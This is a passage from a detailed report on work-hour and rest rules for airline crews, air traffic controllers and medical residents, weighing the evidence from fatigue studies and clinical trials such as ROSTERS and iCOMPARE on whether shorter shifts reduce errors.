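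Europe is stricter about rest than the United States. At a crew's home base, the minimum rest is 12 hours or the length of the previous duty, whichever is longer. A crew that finishes a 13-hour duty at 7 p.m. could report again at 5 a.m. under the American rule, but not until 8 a.m. under the European one. For pilots on call at home, Europe also limits time awake to 18 hours across the standby and flight duty combined.

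When the EU adopted these rules in 2014, it told EASA to keep checking whether they worked. EASA commissioned two studies in which pilots and cabin crew kept sleep diaries and rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 during normal work. The researchers focused on the rating at the start of the last descent and counted 7 or more as high fatigue. A 7 means "sleepy, but no effort to keep awake", and a 9 means fighting sleep. In a driving experiment they cite, almost half of the drivers became significantly more likely to crash or drive erratically within minutes of rating themselves 7, and almost all did after they rated themselves 8 or 9.

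In the combined results reported in *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL2.0)* (Sallinen, Åkerstedt and colleagues, 2025), crews had high fatigue on 16% of daytime duties, 32% of night duties and 42% of night duties longer than ten hours, by their own ratings. The difference between night duties above and below ten hours was not significant after adjustment for other factors. Timing mattered more than length, as the odds of high fatigue on duties that started before 2 a.m. and ended at 6 a.m. or later were eight times those on daytime duties. The American crew that reports at 1 a.m. and works its full nine hours would fall into this group, so even the stricter American cap allows these duties.

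Long days were tiring too. Crews who started at a good time of day and worked more than 13 hours reported high fatigue 40% of the time, although this is based on only 25 duties. The number of flights affected fatigue separately from the length of the duty. That is better evidence than the FAA had in 2010 for reducing the cap as flights are added, but it shows only that crews felt sleepier, not whether they made more mistakes.

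The crews also took short reaction-time tests, which showed no significant difference between any of the demanding duties and the ordinary ones. The crews may have been sleepy but still performing normally. Sallinen and colleagues concluded instead that the test was not sensitive enough when crews took it unsupervised during real work. This is plausible, since the same test detects sleep loss very well in the laboratory, but it means the conclusion about night flying depends on how tired the crews said they were.

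EASA concluded from the first study that hour limits alone are not enough to prevent high fatigue on night flights. European rules already required airlines to use fatigue risk management for night duties longer than ten hours, and regulators have since extended this to all night duties and late arrivals. In *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL2.0)*, a companion report from the second study, Roelen, Marsman and van Drongelen (2025) judged the basic design of the limits sound. They warned that tightening the limits further could be ineffective because so many factors interact, and recommended measures suited to each airline's operation.

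Pilots' use of controlled rest suggests that they expect to be tired at night. Controlled rest is a short nap that one pilot may take in the cockpit while the other flies. It is meant for unexpected fatigue, but in almost 30% of cases pilots used it for fatigue they had expected.

*Effectiveness of flight time limitations for aircrew members*, from NLR, the Dutch institute that led the second study, says that the results validated the current approach. The results do support the design of the limits, since long duties, night work and extra flights all made crews more tired. They are less convincing as support for the specific numbers of hours, because Roelen and colleagues classed a sleepiness rating of 7 to 8 as hazardous but did not say how often crews could reach it before a schedule became unacceptable. Without such a threshold, the studies can show that night duties are about twice as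 likely as day duties to leave crews very sleepy, but not whether night duties are safe enough.

According to EASA's *Fatigue Risk Management*, the agency's latest proposal, from February 2026, would set common limits for other kinds of flying: air taxis, air ambulances and single-pilot commercial flights. These still follow older European rules and some national ones. According to the same guidance, no crew member should feel pressure to agree to an extension.

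### Do longer duties lead to more accidents?

Sleepiness ratings are only indirect evidence about safety. Goode, an economist at the FAA, studied 55 accidents on US airlines between 1978 and 1999 that involved human error and for which investigators knew what the pilots had done in the previous 72 hours. He compared how far into the duty period the accidents happened with how captains' duty hours were distributed at ten airlines during one month of 1999. The expected numbers below are how many accidents each group would have had if the risk had been the same in every hour.

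| Hour of the duty period | Share of duty hours | Accidents | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 35% | 15 | 19.0 | 0.79 |
| 4–6 | 33% | 15 | 17.9 | 0.84 |
| 7–9 | 23% | 14 | 12.6 | 1.11 |
| 10–12 | 9% | 8 | 4.9 | 1.65 |
| 13 or more | 1% | 3 | 0.5 | 5.62 |

The last ratio, which people often quote, is based on three accidents. Even if the duty hours are exactly right, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 16. Combining the last two rows is more reliable and gives 11 accidents from the tenth hour onwards, about twice the expected 5.4.

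Even that figure may be too high. The data for nine of the ten airlines came from planned schedules, while the accidents were counted by the hours pilots had actually worked. Delays make real days longer than planned, so the comparison probably understates how many hours pilots spent in long duties and overstates the risk of those hours. Duty periods also begin with preparation on the ground and end with a landing, which would push accidents towards the later hours even if nobody got tired. Goode also did not separate long duties from late ones, so some of the effect could come from the time of day.

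Goode cautioned that the result depends on one month in 1999 being typical of more than 20 years. He thought it was, because the rules had changed little, and concluded that limits on duty time would reduce risk. But he found that risk rose gradually, with no sudden increase at any point. His data therefore support a cap but don't show whether a crew that reports at 6 a.m. should stop after 12, 13 or 14 hours.

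## How do the rest rules for air traffic controllers work?

American air traffic controllers must have ten hours off between shifts and normally take a break after two hours of handling traffic. Their job is closer to plan review than a pilot's or a medical resident's, because they spend much of their time judging what other people are doing or want to do. They watch displays, compare the paths of aircraft, approve or refuse pilots' requests, and step in when two aircraft get too close.

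Controllers aren't an exact match for reviewers, because they also give instructions of their own and aircraft keep moving while they think, whereas a plan can often wait until someone has read it. Pilots repeat instructions back, which lets the controller catch misunderstandings, and some towers have software that warns of conflicts on the runway. Even experienced controllers can miss up to 10% of potential conflicts between aircraft, according to *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations*, a 2024 report that three sleep scientists wrote for the FAA. That figure comes from research on how people spot conflicts, so it doesn't show how many more a tired controller would miss.

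### The limits on hours and rest

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maximum hours* (2025) sets the outer limits, which go back to 1962. A controller may not work more than ten hours in a row, or more than ten hours in any 24 without having had eight hours of rest. With that rest, a controller can work 16 hours in 24, for example from 6 a.m. to 4 p.m. and then from midnight to 6 a.m.

Stricter rest rules come from FAA and NATCA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), an agreement between the agency and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union. Before it, the minimum was nine hours off before a day shift and eight before a midnight shift, meaning one with most of its hours between 10:30 p.m. and 6:30 a.m. The agreement raised the minimum to ten hours between all shifts and to 12 hours before and after a midnight shift, but FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025)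 suspended the 12 hours beforehand for the whole of 2026. That leaves these limits in December 2026:

| What the rule covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Work without a rest period | 10 hours |
| Work in any 24 hours | 10 hours, or more after 8 hours of rest |
| Rest before any shift | 10 hours |
| Rest after a midnight shift | 12 hours |
| Time off each week | 24 hours in a row in every 7 days |

Air traffic controllers and airline pilots both get ten hours of rest, but only the pilots' rest must include an opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. A long commute therefore leaves controllers less time to sleep. Controllers may work up to ten hours at any time of day, whereas the limit for pilots is lower at night.

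The ten-hour cap applies only to operational duty, which means handling traffic. The panel found no limit on shifts spent on training or office work, although these keep people awake just as long.

### The 2-2-1 schedule

Many controllers who work nights follow a schedule called the 2-2-1, or the "rattler". It consists of two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and one midnight shift, with each change moving the start time earlier. The table shows one way to arrange it under the rest rules in force before 2025. The sleep figures are averages from logs that 95 controllers at the Miami control centre kept for a 1995 study by the FAA's Civil Aeromedical Institute. Those controllers' shift times may have differed somewhat from the ones shown.

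| Shift | Time off beforehand | Average sleep beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 to 10 p.m. | 80 hours | about 8 hours |
| Tuesday 2 to 10 p.m. | 16 hours | about 8 hours |
| Wednesday 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 9 hours | 5 hours |
| Thursday 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. | 15 hours | 5 hours |
| Thursday 10 p.m. to Friday 6 a.m. | 8 hours | 2.4 hours |

The controller has 15 hours off before Thursday morning's shift but still gets too little sleep, because a 6 a.m. start means getting up at perhaps 5 a.m. and few people can fall asleep early enough to compensate. The eight hours off before the midnight shift are worse for sleep because they fall in the afternoon and evening and include two commutes and a meal. A controller who gets up at 5 a.m. on Thursday and sleeps for 2.4 hours before the midnight shift will have had only that sleep in the 25 hours before the shift ends. The Lexington controller had almost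 the same turnaround, with nine hours off instead of eight.

The 2026 rules do not prevent this schedule. With ten hours between shifts, Wednesday's shift would start at 8 a.m. and the midnight shift would run from midnight to 8 a.m. Requiring 12 hours off before a midnight shift would not have prevented it either. For 2025 only, the agreement allowed controllers on flexible schedules to work as little as six hours on the shift before a midnight shift. They could have worked from 5 to 11 a.m. and returned 12 hours later, at 11 p.m., with more time for a nap but an earlier start that morning.

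Some controllers like the schedule because it gives them a long weekend. They work five shifts in about four days and then have 80 hours off, according to CNN's *FAA to increase time off between air traffic controller shifts after report* (2024). They also work only one night a week. The union has defended the schedule by arguing that NASA's research showed fewer periods of fatigue risk over the whole schedule, as long as controllers got proper rest, according to PBS's *FAA controllers working exhausting schedules*.

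The panel doubted that the schedule was as popular as people often say. It cited a survey of more than 4,000 controllers, published by the FAA in 2001, in which 86.5% named fatigue or sleep problems as a disadvantage of their shift system. Asked what they would prefer, controllers most often chose to stay on the same shift for weeks or months before changing. These answers are about 25 years old, and the panel wanted the FAA to ask again. Controllers may well like the long weekend but dislike the short turnarounds that make it possible.

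The evidence on performance is more mixed than the evidence on sleep. Koenig (1997) described a laboratory test in which controllers on a simulated 2-2-1 did not perform significantly worse until the midnight shift at the end. A 1973 FAA study compared the 2-2-1 with five midnight shifts in a row and found too little difference in stress to matter. Later FAA studies compared it with clockwise schedules, in which shifts move to later hours, and some found performance no worse or even better on the 2-2-1. The panel fairly objected that the alternatives in these studies were tiring as well, but this also means that replacing the 2-2-1 with blocks of night shifts might not help. The studies leave little doubt that the final night is the weak point, but they do not identify a better way to share out the nights.

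### The NASA study and the 2024 panel

The FAA asked NASA to study controllers' fatigue, and Orasanu, Parke and colleagues published the results in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Schedule Changes for Air Traffic Service (ATS) Providers* (2012). They surveyed 3,268 controllers and monitored the sleep and alertness of more than 200 at 30 facilities, NBC Philadelphia reported. The monitored controllers averaged 5.8 hours of sleep a day over the working week, but only 3.1 hours before midnight shifts. The most tiring schedules had five midnight shifts or several six-day weeks in a row.

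In the survey, 61% of controllers said they had caught themselves about to doze off at work in the past year, as did 70% of those with regular midnight shifts. The small gap suggests that night work is only part of the problem. Eighteen percent reported an operational event, such as an error, in the past year, and 56% of those, or about one in ten of all controllers surveyed, thought fatigue had contributed. But people explaining a mistake may blame tiredness too readily or fail to notice it, and it's unclear from the survey how many of these events would have happened without fatigue.

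More than a decade later, in December 2023, FAA administrator Michael Whitaker asked for the new review. The three scientists had ten weeks to complete it. They visited four facilities, held about 25 meetings and analysed some 747,000 records of working hours and days off, covering 10,363 controllers in the first ten weeks of 2024. Almost three quarters of the controllers averaged 40 hours a week or less, and a similar share of operational shifts lasted about eight hours or less.

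The 2-2-1 schedule was still common. Its most distinctive feature is a midnight shift that begins on the day the controller finished a day shift, and 69% of midnight shifts in January 2024 followed this pattern. Over the ten weeks, 99.6% of these same-day turnarounds gave the controller at least eight hours off, the minimum at the time. The panel found some breaches, but most controllers followed the rules, which allowed them to work through the night after two to three and a half hours of sleep.

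The panel urged the FAA to act quickly on four of its 58 proposals:

- Abolish the 2-2-1 and replace it with a schedule that takes account of sleep and the body clock.
- Require enough time off before every shift, for example 10 to 12 hours, and possibly more before midnight shifts. This should also cover shifts without traffic duties.
- Find out why some schedules had broken the rules and prevent it from happening again, without punishing anyone for past cases.
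- Combine the hour limits and the FAA's fatigue risk management into a single system.

The last proposal reflects the panel's wider criticism that the FAA had run fatigue risk management for controllers for 13 years with little sign that anyone had checked whether it reduced fatigue. The equivalent of one and a half full-time staff worked mainly on managing fatigue risk.

The panel based its case for abolishing the 2-2-1 schedule on what is known about sleep and on controllers' own accounts. The panel did not measure sleep or propose a specific replacement. It described its analysis of the records as exploratory and knew of no accident or error linked to the breaches it found. The evidence is enough to justify longer rest before a night shift, since several studies found a large loss of sleep, but it doesn't show how many errors a new schedule would prevent.

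Whitaker (2024), in *Updated Fatigue Rules*, ordered the longer rest periods at once. The agreement with the union followed in July and also set up a working group to propose alternatives that would end the 2-2-1 schedule. But NATCA's *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025) told members that schedules could still rotate counterclockwise in 2026, and that the two sides would review the 2-2-1 for 2027.

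### Two hours at a position

The union contract nominally limits American controllers to two consecutive hours at a position before a break. A position is one controller's share of the work, such as a runway or a block of airspace. This limit is separate from the rest rules and addresses continuous time spent working rather than lack of sleep.

Similarly, the United Kingdom's scheme for controllers' hours normally requires a break of at least 30 minutes after two hours of operational duty. Units with light, irregular traffic may extend this period to up to four hours if they lengthen the break in proportion. The European Union's rostering rule instead requires each provider of air traffic control to set its own maximum time at work without a break, and its own limits on shift length, night duties and rest. A busy approach unit and a quiet tower can therefore have different limits, but an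 inspector has no common figure to enforce.

The evidence for breaks is stronger than the evidence for a two-hour limit. The panel cites Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, which grew out of concern about wartime radar operators. Mackworth had people watch for rare signals for two hours, and their detection rate fell most in the first half hour. Two hours would be far too long if controllers' work were like that task, but a controller with steady traffic talks to pilots and makes decisions, which may hold attention better than waiting for a signal. The panel asked the FAA to find out whether the limit should be shorter or longer, and whether one limit suits every facility and time of day.

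British rules allow longer spells at quiet units on the assumption that light work is less tiring. That makes sense for mental effort, but a sleepy person is more likely to nod off when little is happening. The controller who fell asleep in Brisbane had no traffic. Longer spells at quiet positions are therefore easier to justify in the afternoon than at 4 a.m.

Every break also requires a handover. In the FAA's standard procedure, the incoming controller first studies the displays. The outgoing controller then goes through a checklist that includes weather, equipment, runway closures and traffic. The incoming controller asks any questions and then states that he or she has taken over. The outgoing controller stays to check for anything they missed.

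This routine matters because American analyses have found that controllers' errors cluster in the first minutes after a change of position, when the incoming controller may not yet have a full picture of the traffic. Simple counts exaggerate the cluster because every spell includes a first ten minutes, but only long spells include a second hour. Shorter spells also require more handovers. Staffing one position around the clock takes 12 changes a day with two-hour spells and 24 with one-hour spells. If each change carries some risk, a shorter limit is safer only when it prevents more errors from tiredness than it adds through handovers.

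### Naps on the night shift

Breaks at night can be long enough for sleep. When traffic is light, two controllers on a midnight shift can take turns resting while the other handles the combined positions. The FAA does not allow this until 90 minutes into the shift or 1:30 a.m., whichever is later. The panel guessed that the rule was meant to let both controllers get to know the traffic, but it found no clear reason for choosing 90 minutes.

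Two trials tested naps with working controllers. *The Effects of Napping on Night Shift Performance* (Della Rocco and colleagues, 2000) randomly assigned 60 controllers to a two-hour nap, a 45-minute nap or no nap during a simulated midnight shift. By the end of the shift, both nap groups did better on a vigilance test than the no-nap group, and the two-hour group did best. *Scheduled napping as a countermeasure to sleepiness in air traffic controllers* (Signal and colleagues, 2009) studied 28 controllers on real night shifts. The controllers had 40 minutes to nap, took about 19 minutes to fall asleep and slept lightly for about 18. Even so, reaction tests and recordings of brain activity showed that they were more alert afterwards than on nights without a nap.

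Grogginess is the main drawback of napping. It tends to be worse after a nap of an hour or two, so the nap that helped most by the end of the shift may also be the riskiest to wake from. The break has to include time for the controller to recover before taking over traffic. In 2010, a working group on controllers' fatigue recommended breaks of two and a half hours on midnight shifts. The union contract sets no minimum and allows a supervisor to call controllers back early if traffic picks up, which could put someone in charge of aircraft minutes after waking.

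American officials resisted naps for reasons that had little to do with these results. In 2011, after nearly a dozen incidents in which controllers had fallen asleep at work or failed to answer pilots, the public saw sleeping controllers as a scandal. Ray LaHood, then transportation secretary, refused to pay controllers to nap. The FAA stopped leaving one controller alone on most night shifts and required nine hours off before a day shift, but its rules still banned sleeping whenever a controller had assigned duties. The panel warned that this wording could discourage controllers from sleeping on breaks, although sleep works better than caffeine or a walk.

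The 2024 agreement allowed controllers to nap during authorised breaks on midnight shifts once they had received training material on how to wake up fully before returning to work. From August 6, 2026, FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026) limits the ban on sleeping to the areas where controllers handle aircraft.

Controllers can still nap only if a colleague can take over. If one of two controllers calls in sick and nobody can replace them, the other may get no long break. Controllers have the right to declare themselves too tired to work, but someone alone in a tower at 4 a.m. may have no practical way to use that right. The panel suggested keeping staff on call, extending the previous shift or temporarily closing part of the airspace so that a lone controller could rest.

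## Did shorter shifts for medical residents reduce errors?

Whether shorter shifts reduce errors seems to depend on who covers the hours that residents no longer work. In a trial published in 2004, researchers at Harvard shortened residents' shifts in two intensive care units and added another doctor, and serious errors fell. Much the same team later shortened shifts in six children's intensive care units. Each doctor there ended up with more patients, and serious errors rose (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, 2020).

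The doctors in both trials were residents, who have finished medical school and are training in a specialty. First-year residents are called interns. Residents examine patients, prescribe drugs and carry out procedures, so they act more than they review. A radiologist reading scans overnight is closer to a reviewer, but the resident trials are the best evidence on what happens when a profession cuts its hours.

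### The limits in 2026

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits US training programmes, limits residents' working hours. Under its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), residents may work up to 80 hours a week and must have one day in seven free, both averaged over four weeks. A shift may last 24 hours, plus up to four more for handovers and teaching. After 24 hours on call in the hospital, a resident must have at least 14 hours off. Between other shifts, residents "should" have eight hours off, but they may choose to stay late or come back early for a patient.

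A resident who gets up at 6 a.m., starts at 7 and works the full 28 hours allowed leaves at 11 a.m. the next day. Without a nap, the resident will have been awake for 29 hours, an hour longer than the volunteers in the alcohol comparison. An American controller would have had to stop after ten hours, and an airline pilot who started at the same time would have had to stop after 14 at most. During the last four hours, residents may not take on new patients, work in outpatient clinics or start a new procedure.

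The European Union's Working Time Directive limits the average working week to 48 hours, including for doctors in training, although member states may let individuals opt out.

The American limits date from 2003. *Doctors' Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* attributes the death of Libby Zion in New York in 1984 to a tired junior doctor's error, and describes it as an event that people often cite as a turning point. In 2008 the body now called the National Academy of Medicine recommended that no resident work more than 16 hours without sleep, and that hospitals get the staff to make this possible. In 2011 the ACGME adopted the 16-hour limit, but only for interns. Landrigan and colleagues point out that it set no firm limits on workload and provided no money for extra staff.

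| | 2003 | 2011 | Since 2017 | Proposed for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weekly limit | 80 hours | 80 hours | 80 hours | 80 hours |
| Longest shift, interns | 24 + 6 hours | 16 hours | 24 + 4 hours | 24 + 4 hours |
| Longest shift, other residents | 24 + 6 hours | 24 + 4 hours | 24 + 4 hours | 24 + 4 hours |
| Time off after a 24-hour shift | 10 hours | 14 hours | 14 hours | 12 hours |

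The ACGME dropped the 16-hour limit in 2017. Public Citizen, a consumer group, accused it of giving in to pressure from organised medicine, according to *ACGME work-hour proposal extends limit to 28 consecutive hours for residents* in Becker's Hospital Review.

On September 8, 2026, the ACGME proposed a major revision that would take effect on July 1, 2028. It would keep the weekly limit and the 24-hour shift, cut the time off after such a shift from 14 hours to 12, and delete the additional hour limits that individual specialties have set. Comments closed on October 23, according to an ACGME (2026) newsletter, and the ACGME had not announced a decision by early December. It plans to give an update at its 2027 conference, according to AAIM's *ACGME Opens Fellowship CPR Stakeholder Survey* (2026).

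Reducing the minimum rest after a 24-hour shift from 14 hours to 12 could matter. Under the current rule, a resident who finishes a 24-hour shift at 7 a.m. cannot return before 9 p.m. Under the proposal, the hospital could schedule the resident for a 12-hour night shift starting at 7 p.m. the same day. The resident would then have worked 36 hours out of 48, with all the time off in the daytime, when sleep is difficult. The weekly limit would prevent a programme from doing this often.

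The draft guards against misuse of averaging by requiring each rotation to comply separately, as the current rules already do. In its example, a resident works 100 hours a week for two weeks on one rotation and 50 hours a week for two weeks on another. The four-week average is only 75 hours, but the schedule breaks the rule because the first rotation exceeds the limit.

### The Harvard trial

The Harvard trial randomly assigned interns in a medical and a coronary intensive care unit in Boston to one of two schedules. Every other shift on the traditional schedule lasted 24 hours or more, while the alternative was meant to limit all shifts to about 16 hours. Physician observers followed the interns at work. Two other physicians, who did not know which schedule an intern was on, then judged each suspected error.

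In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) counted 136.0 serious errors by interns per 1,000 patient-days (one patient in the unit for one day) on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the shorter one. Interns therefore made 36% more serious errors when they worked the long shifts, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

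Lockley, Cronin and colleagues (2004) measured the interns' sleep in a companion study. Interns worked an average of 65 hours a week on the shorter schedule, compared with 85 on the traditional one, and slept almost six hours more per week. Electrodes near their eyes recorded the slow rolling movements of someone nodding off. During night work, these movements were less than half as frequent on the shorter schedule.

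Interns on the shorter schedule worked about 20 hours a week less, but four of them shared the work that three did on the traditional schedule. Total intern hours barely changed, from 255 a week (three interns at 85 hours) to 260 (four at 65). Each intern's daily workload therefore stayed about the same, which makes this trial a fairly clean test of the effects of hours and sleep. Adopting the shorter schedule would be expensive, because a hospital would need a third more interns.

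The trial was also limited to two units of one hospital, and the observers who followed the interns almost certainly knew their schedule. Its count of serious errors included near misses, such as a dangerous prescription that a pharmacist stopped in time. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, a later study by some of the same researchers, acknowledges that the trial was too small to show whether long shifts led to more injuries, although its results suggested they did.

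### Trials of more flexible hours

Two larger trials tested the opposite change by letting some hospitals ignore the limits on shift length and time off between shifts, while keeping the 80-hour weekly limit at every hospital. Both were non-inferiority trials, in which researchers decide beforehand how much extra harm they would tolerate and then test whether they can rule out anything worse.

In the first trial, FIRST, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues randomly assigned 118 general surgery programmes to the 2011 rules or to flexible hours, according to a US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *National cluster-randomized trial of duty-hour flexibility in surgical training* (2017). Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% of the flexible group and 9.0% of the standard group died or had a serious complication. The odds ratio, from a model that allowed for the grouping of patients within hospitals, was 0.96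 (92% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.06). A large increase in harm is therefore unlikely, but the odds could still have been up to 6% higher with flexible hours.

The FIRST trial did not compare tired surgeons with rested ones. Residents in the flexible group used the flexibility only once or twice a month, according to *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements*, a 2025 review by Lark, Airhart and colleagues, so the two groups could have been working similar hours on most days. Landrigan and colleagues add that first-year surgical residents, whose limits differed most between the groups, spend most of their time outside the operating room. The ACGME, the American Board of Surgery and the American College of Surgeons helped to fund the trial, The Hospitalist reported.

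The iCOMPARE trial randomly assigned 63 internal medicine programmes to flexible or standard hours and compared deaths within 30 days of hospital admission. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019) reports that mortality went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. The researchers had set one percentage point as the largest acceptable difference between these changes. The upper end of their one-sided 95% confidence interval was 0.93 points, just within that limit.

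An increase of one percentage point would be large, because it would mean one more death for every 100 patients. The trial ruled out an increase of that size but not a moderate one. Landrigan and colleagues also thought the trial had too little statistical power.

*The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, a systematic review, reports that iCOMPARE's sleep study found no differences in chronic sleep loss, sleepiness or alertness between interns in flexible programmes and those in the comparison group. If the change in hours barely affected interns' sleep, the trial can hardly show whether their sleep affects patient deaths.

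Measuring deaths rather than errors also makes an effect harder to see. Suppose that one death in every 100 resulted from a resident's error, and that long shifts caused 36% more errors, as in the Harvard trial. A mortality rate of 12.5% would then rise by about 0.045 percentage points. iCOMPARE's upper limit was 20 times as large. Nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch many errors before they kill anyone, so two schedules can differ considerably in errors and hardly at all in deaths. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* makes the related point that studies of potential errors or people's impressions of safety do not establish actual harm to patients. Errors are the more relevant measure for a reviewer who is the last check before an action, because nobody else will catch them.

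When the ACGME decided in 2017 to let interns work 24 hours again, only one of the two trials, FIRST, had published results on patients. iCOMPARE's results on deaths did not appear until 2019, although Lark and colleagues write that the findings of both trials guided the decision.

### Shorter shifts with more patients

The ROSTERS trial, which Landrigan and colleagues published in 2020, was much larger than the Harvard one. It ran from July 2013 to March 2017 in six American children's intensive care units. Each unit worked two schedules, one with shifts of 24 hours or more and one with shifts of 16 hours or less. Units had four months to adjust to each schedule, followed by eight months of data collection. The researchers randomised which schedule came first and compared each unit with itself. Physicians followed residents around the clock for a total of 72,102 hours, nurses reviewed patients'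 charts, and two physicians who did not know the schedule classified each incident.

| | Long shifts | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Hours of sleep per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| 24-hour periods with under 4 hours of sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Serious errors by residents, per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Serious errors by all staff, per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

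Residents on shorter shifts slept more and did better on tests of attention, but they made serious errors more often (relative risk 1.53 after adjustment for the unit and the study period, 95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.72). Tiredness is therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

Each resident had 31% more patients on the shorter schedule. This is often called workload compression, where people must fit the same work into fewer hours. Shorter hours alone would have raised the number of patients per resident by only about 10%, so the rest must have come from how the units arranged their staffing and from a small increase in patient numbers. Unlike the Harvard trial, ROSTERS did not require units to add a resident to the rota. Separate research suggests that care may become less safe when an intensive care doctor has more than about seven patients a day, and the residents' average rose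 from just below that number to well above it.

Results also varied widely between units. On the shorter schedule, residents' serious errors rose in three units (relative risks of 1.51, 2.38 and 5.90), showed no clear difference in two, and fell by about three quarters in the sixth (relative risk 0.24). The three units where errors rose had started with the most patients per resident, and the unit where errors fell had started with the fewest. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and six units are too few to establish it.

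The researchers then adjusted the overall result for the number of patients per resident. The relative risk fell from 1.53 to 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.85), which would mean that shorter shifts nearly halved errors when workload was equal. But the adjusted result depended on how the model handled workload. Grouping patient numbers into four bands gave a relative risk of 0.74, and using three bands gave 1.32. The researchers called the model unstable and the findings exploratory.

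This instability isn't surprising, because the researchers calculated only one average workload for each unit on each schedule. The adjustment therefore relied on 12 workload figures, even though the trial covered 38,821 patient-days. Within a unit, the workload figure changed only when the schedule did, so the effects of workload and schedule are very hard to separate. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, French recommendations on staffing in intensive care, state that the difference in errors disappeared after adjustment. That is too definite, since the adjusted estimates ranged from roughly half as many errors to a third more.

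The adjustment also changes what the result means, because the number of patients per resident rose when these hospitals shortened shifts. An administrator who cannot hire anyone therefore faces the unadjusted result, which is bad, while the adjusted result is relevant to one who can hire, and it is uncertain.

Errors by other staff may have risen even more than those by residents. Subtracting the residents' errors from the total leaves about 52 per 1,000 patient-days on the long schedule and 84 on the shorter one. Overloaded residents could have passed work and mistakes on to nurses and senior doctors, but something else in the units could also have changed. The people collecting the data knew which schedule was in use and might have looked harder for errors during one of them. However, the researchers had expected shorter shifts to be safer, so any bias from their expectations should have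 made the shorter schedule look safer.

The contrast with the Harvard trial is still the best clue. Both trials eliminated the same kind of shift, residents slept more in both, and serious errors were counted in much the same way.

| Trial | Hours on the shorter schedule | Workload on the shorter schedule | Outcome | Result of shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 20 fewer a week | about the same | serious errors | 26% fewer |
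| FIRST | same 80-hour limit | left to programmes | deaths and serious complications | no clear difference |
| iCOMPARE | same 80-hour limit | left to programmes | deaths | no clear difference |
| ROSTERS | 6.5 fewer a week | 31% more patients | serious errors | 53% more |

The Harvard and ROSTERS studies differed in more than workload. The Harvard interns were in their first year and cared for adults, while the ROSTERS residents were more experienced and cared for children. The Harvard study also cut hours by three times as much. Another trial, by Parshuram and colleagues, compared shifts of 12, 16 and 24 hours in intensive care and found no difference in harm to patients or in residents' sleepiness at night, so shorter shifts do not guarantee safer care.

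### Do more handovers cancel out the benefit?

The main argument against short shifts is that they create more handovers. When a resident goes home, the person who takes over knows the patient less well, and may not know that a drug caused trouble last night or that a test result is still due. FIRST and iCOMPARE tested flexible hours partly to reduce handovers.

In ROSTERS, the shorter schedule would have increased the number of patients changing doctors each evening by between a third and a half, assuming patients were evenly divided among residents and everyone was at work. On the long schedule, residents worked through the night on every third or fourth shift and kept their daytime patients overnight, so between two thirds and three quarters of patients changed doctors in the evening, compared with all patients on the shorter schedule.

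Even so, handovers probably do not explain the ROSTERS result. Handovers increased in all six units, but errors rose in only three and fell sharply in one. They also increased in the Harvard trial, where errors fell. Some units may have handled them better, although Landrigan and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in the procedures the units used.

Hospitals can also make each handover safer with a structured method such as I-PASS, whose letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the main points, much as a pilot reads back a controller's instruction, so the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding before leaving.

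Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied the I-PASS handover program across 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals. Residents received training, used a standard written document and had senior doctors observe their handovers. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and injuries caused by errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the program began.

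The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a control group, so other improvements could have contributed. Unpreventable injuries from treatment barely changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100 admissions, which suggests that patients had not simply become less vulnerable. Errors fell significantly in only six of the nine hospitals, so the programme may not work equally well everywhere.

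By a rough calculation, I-PASS might let a hospital have 30% more handovers, and possibly many more, without more handover errors than before. This assumes that the whole 23% reduction in medical errors came from better handovers. Because bad handovers cause only some medical errors, the errors caused by each handover would then have fallen by at least 23%. The 30% is close to the smallest increase in handovers estimated for ROSTERS. But Starmer and colleagues did not shorten anyone's shifts, so nobody has directly tested whether I-PASS makes up for shorter ones.

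The ACGME now requires programmes to use structured handovers and monitor them. It also expects them to schedule as few handovers as they reasonably can, and shorter shifts make that harder. In air traffic control, shorter spells at a position also mean more handovers. But the traffic a controller hands over will mostly have changed within the hour, while a resident may hand over several weeks of a patient's history. Replacing someone partway through is more disruptive when their replacement needs to know more to judge the next decision.

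### What residents report

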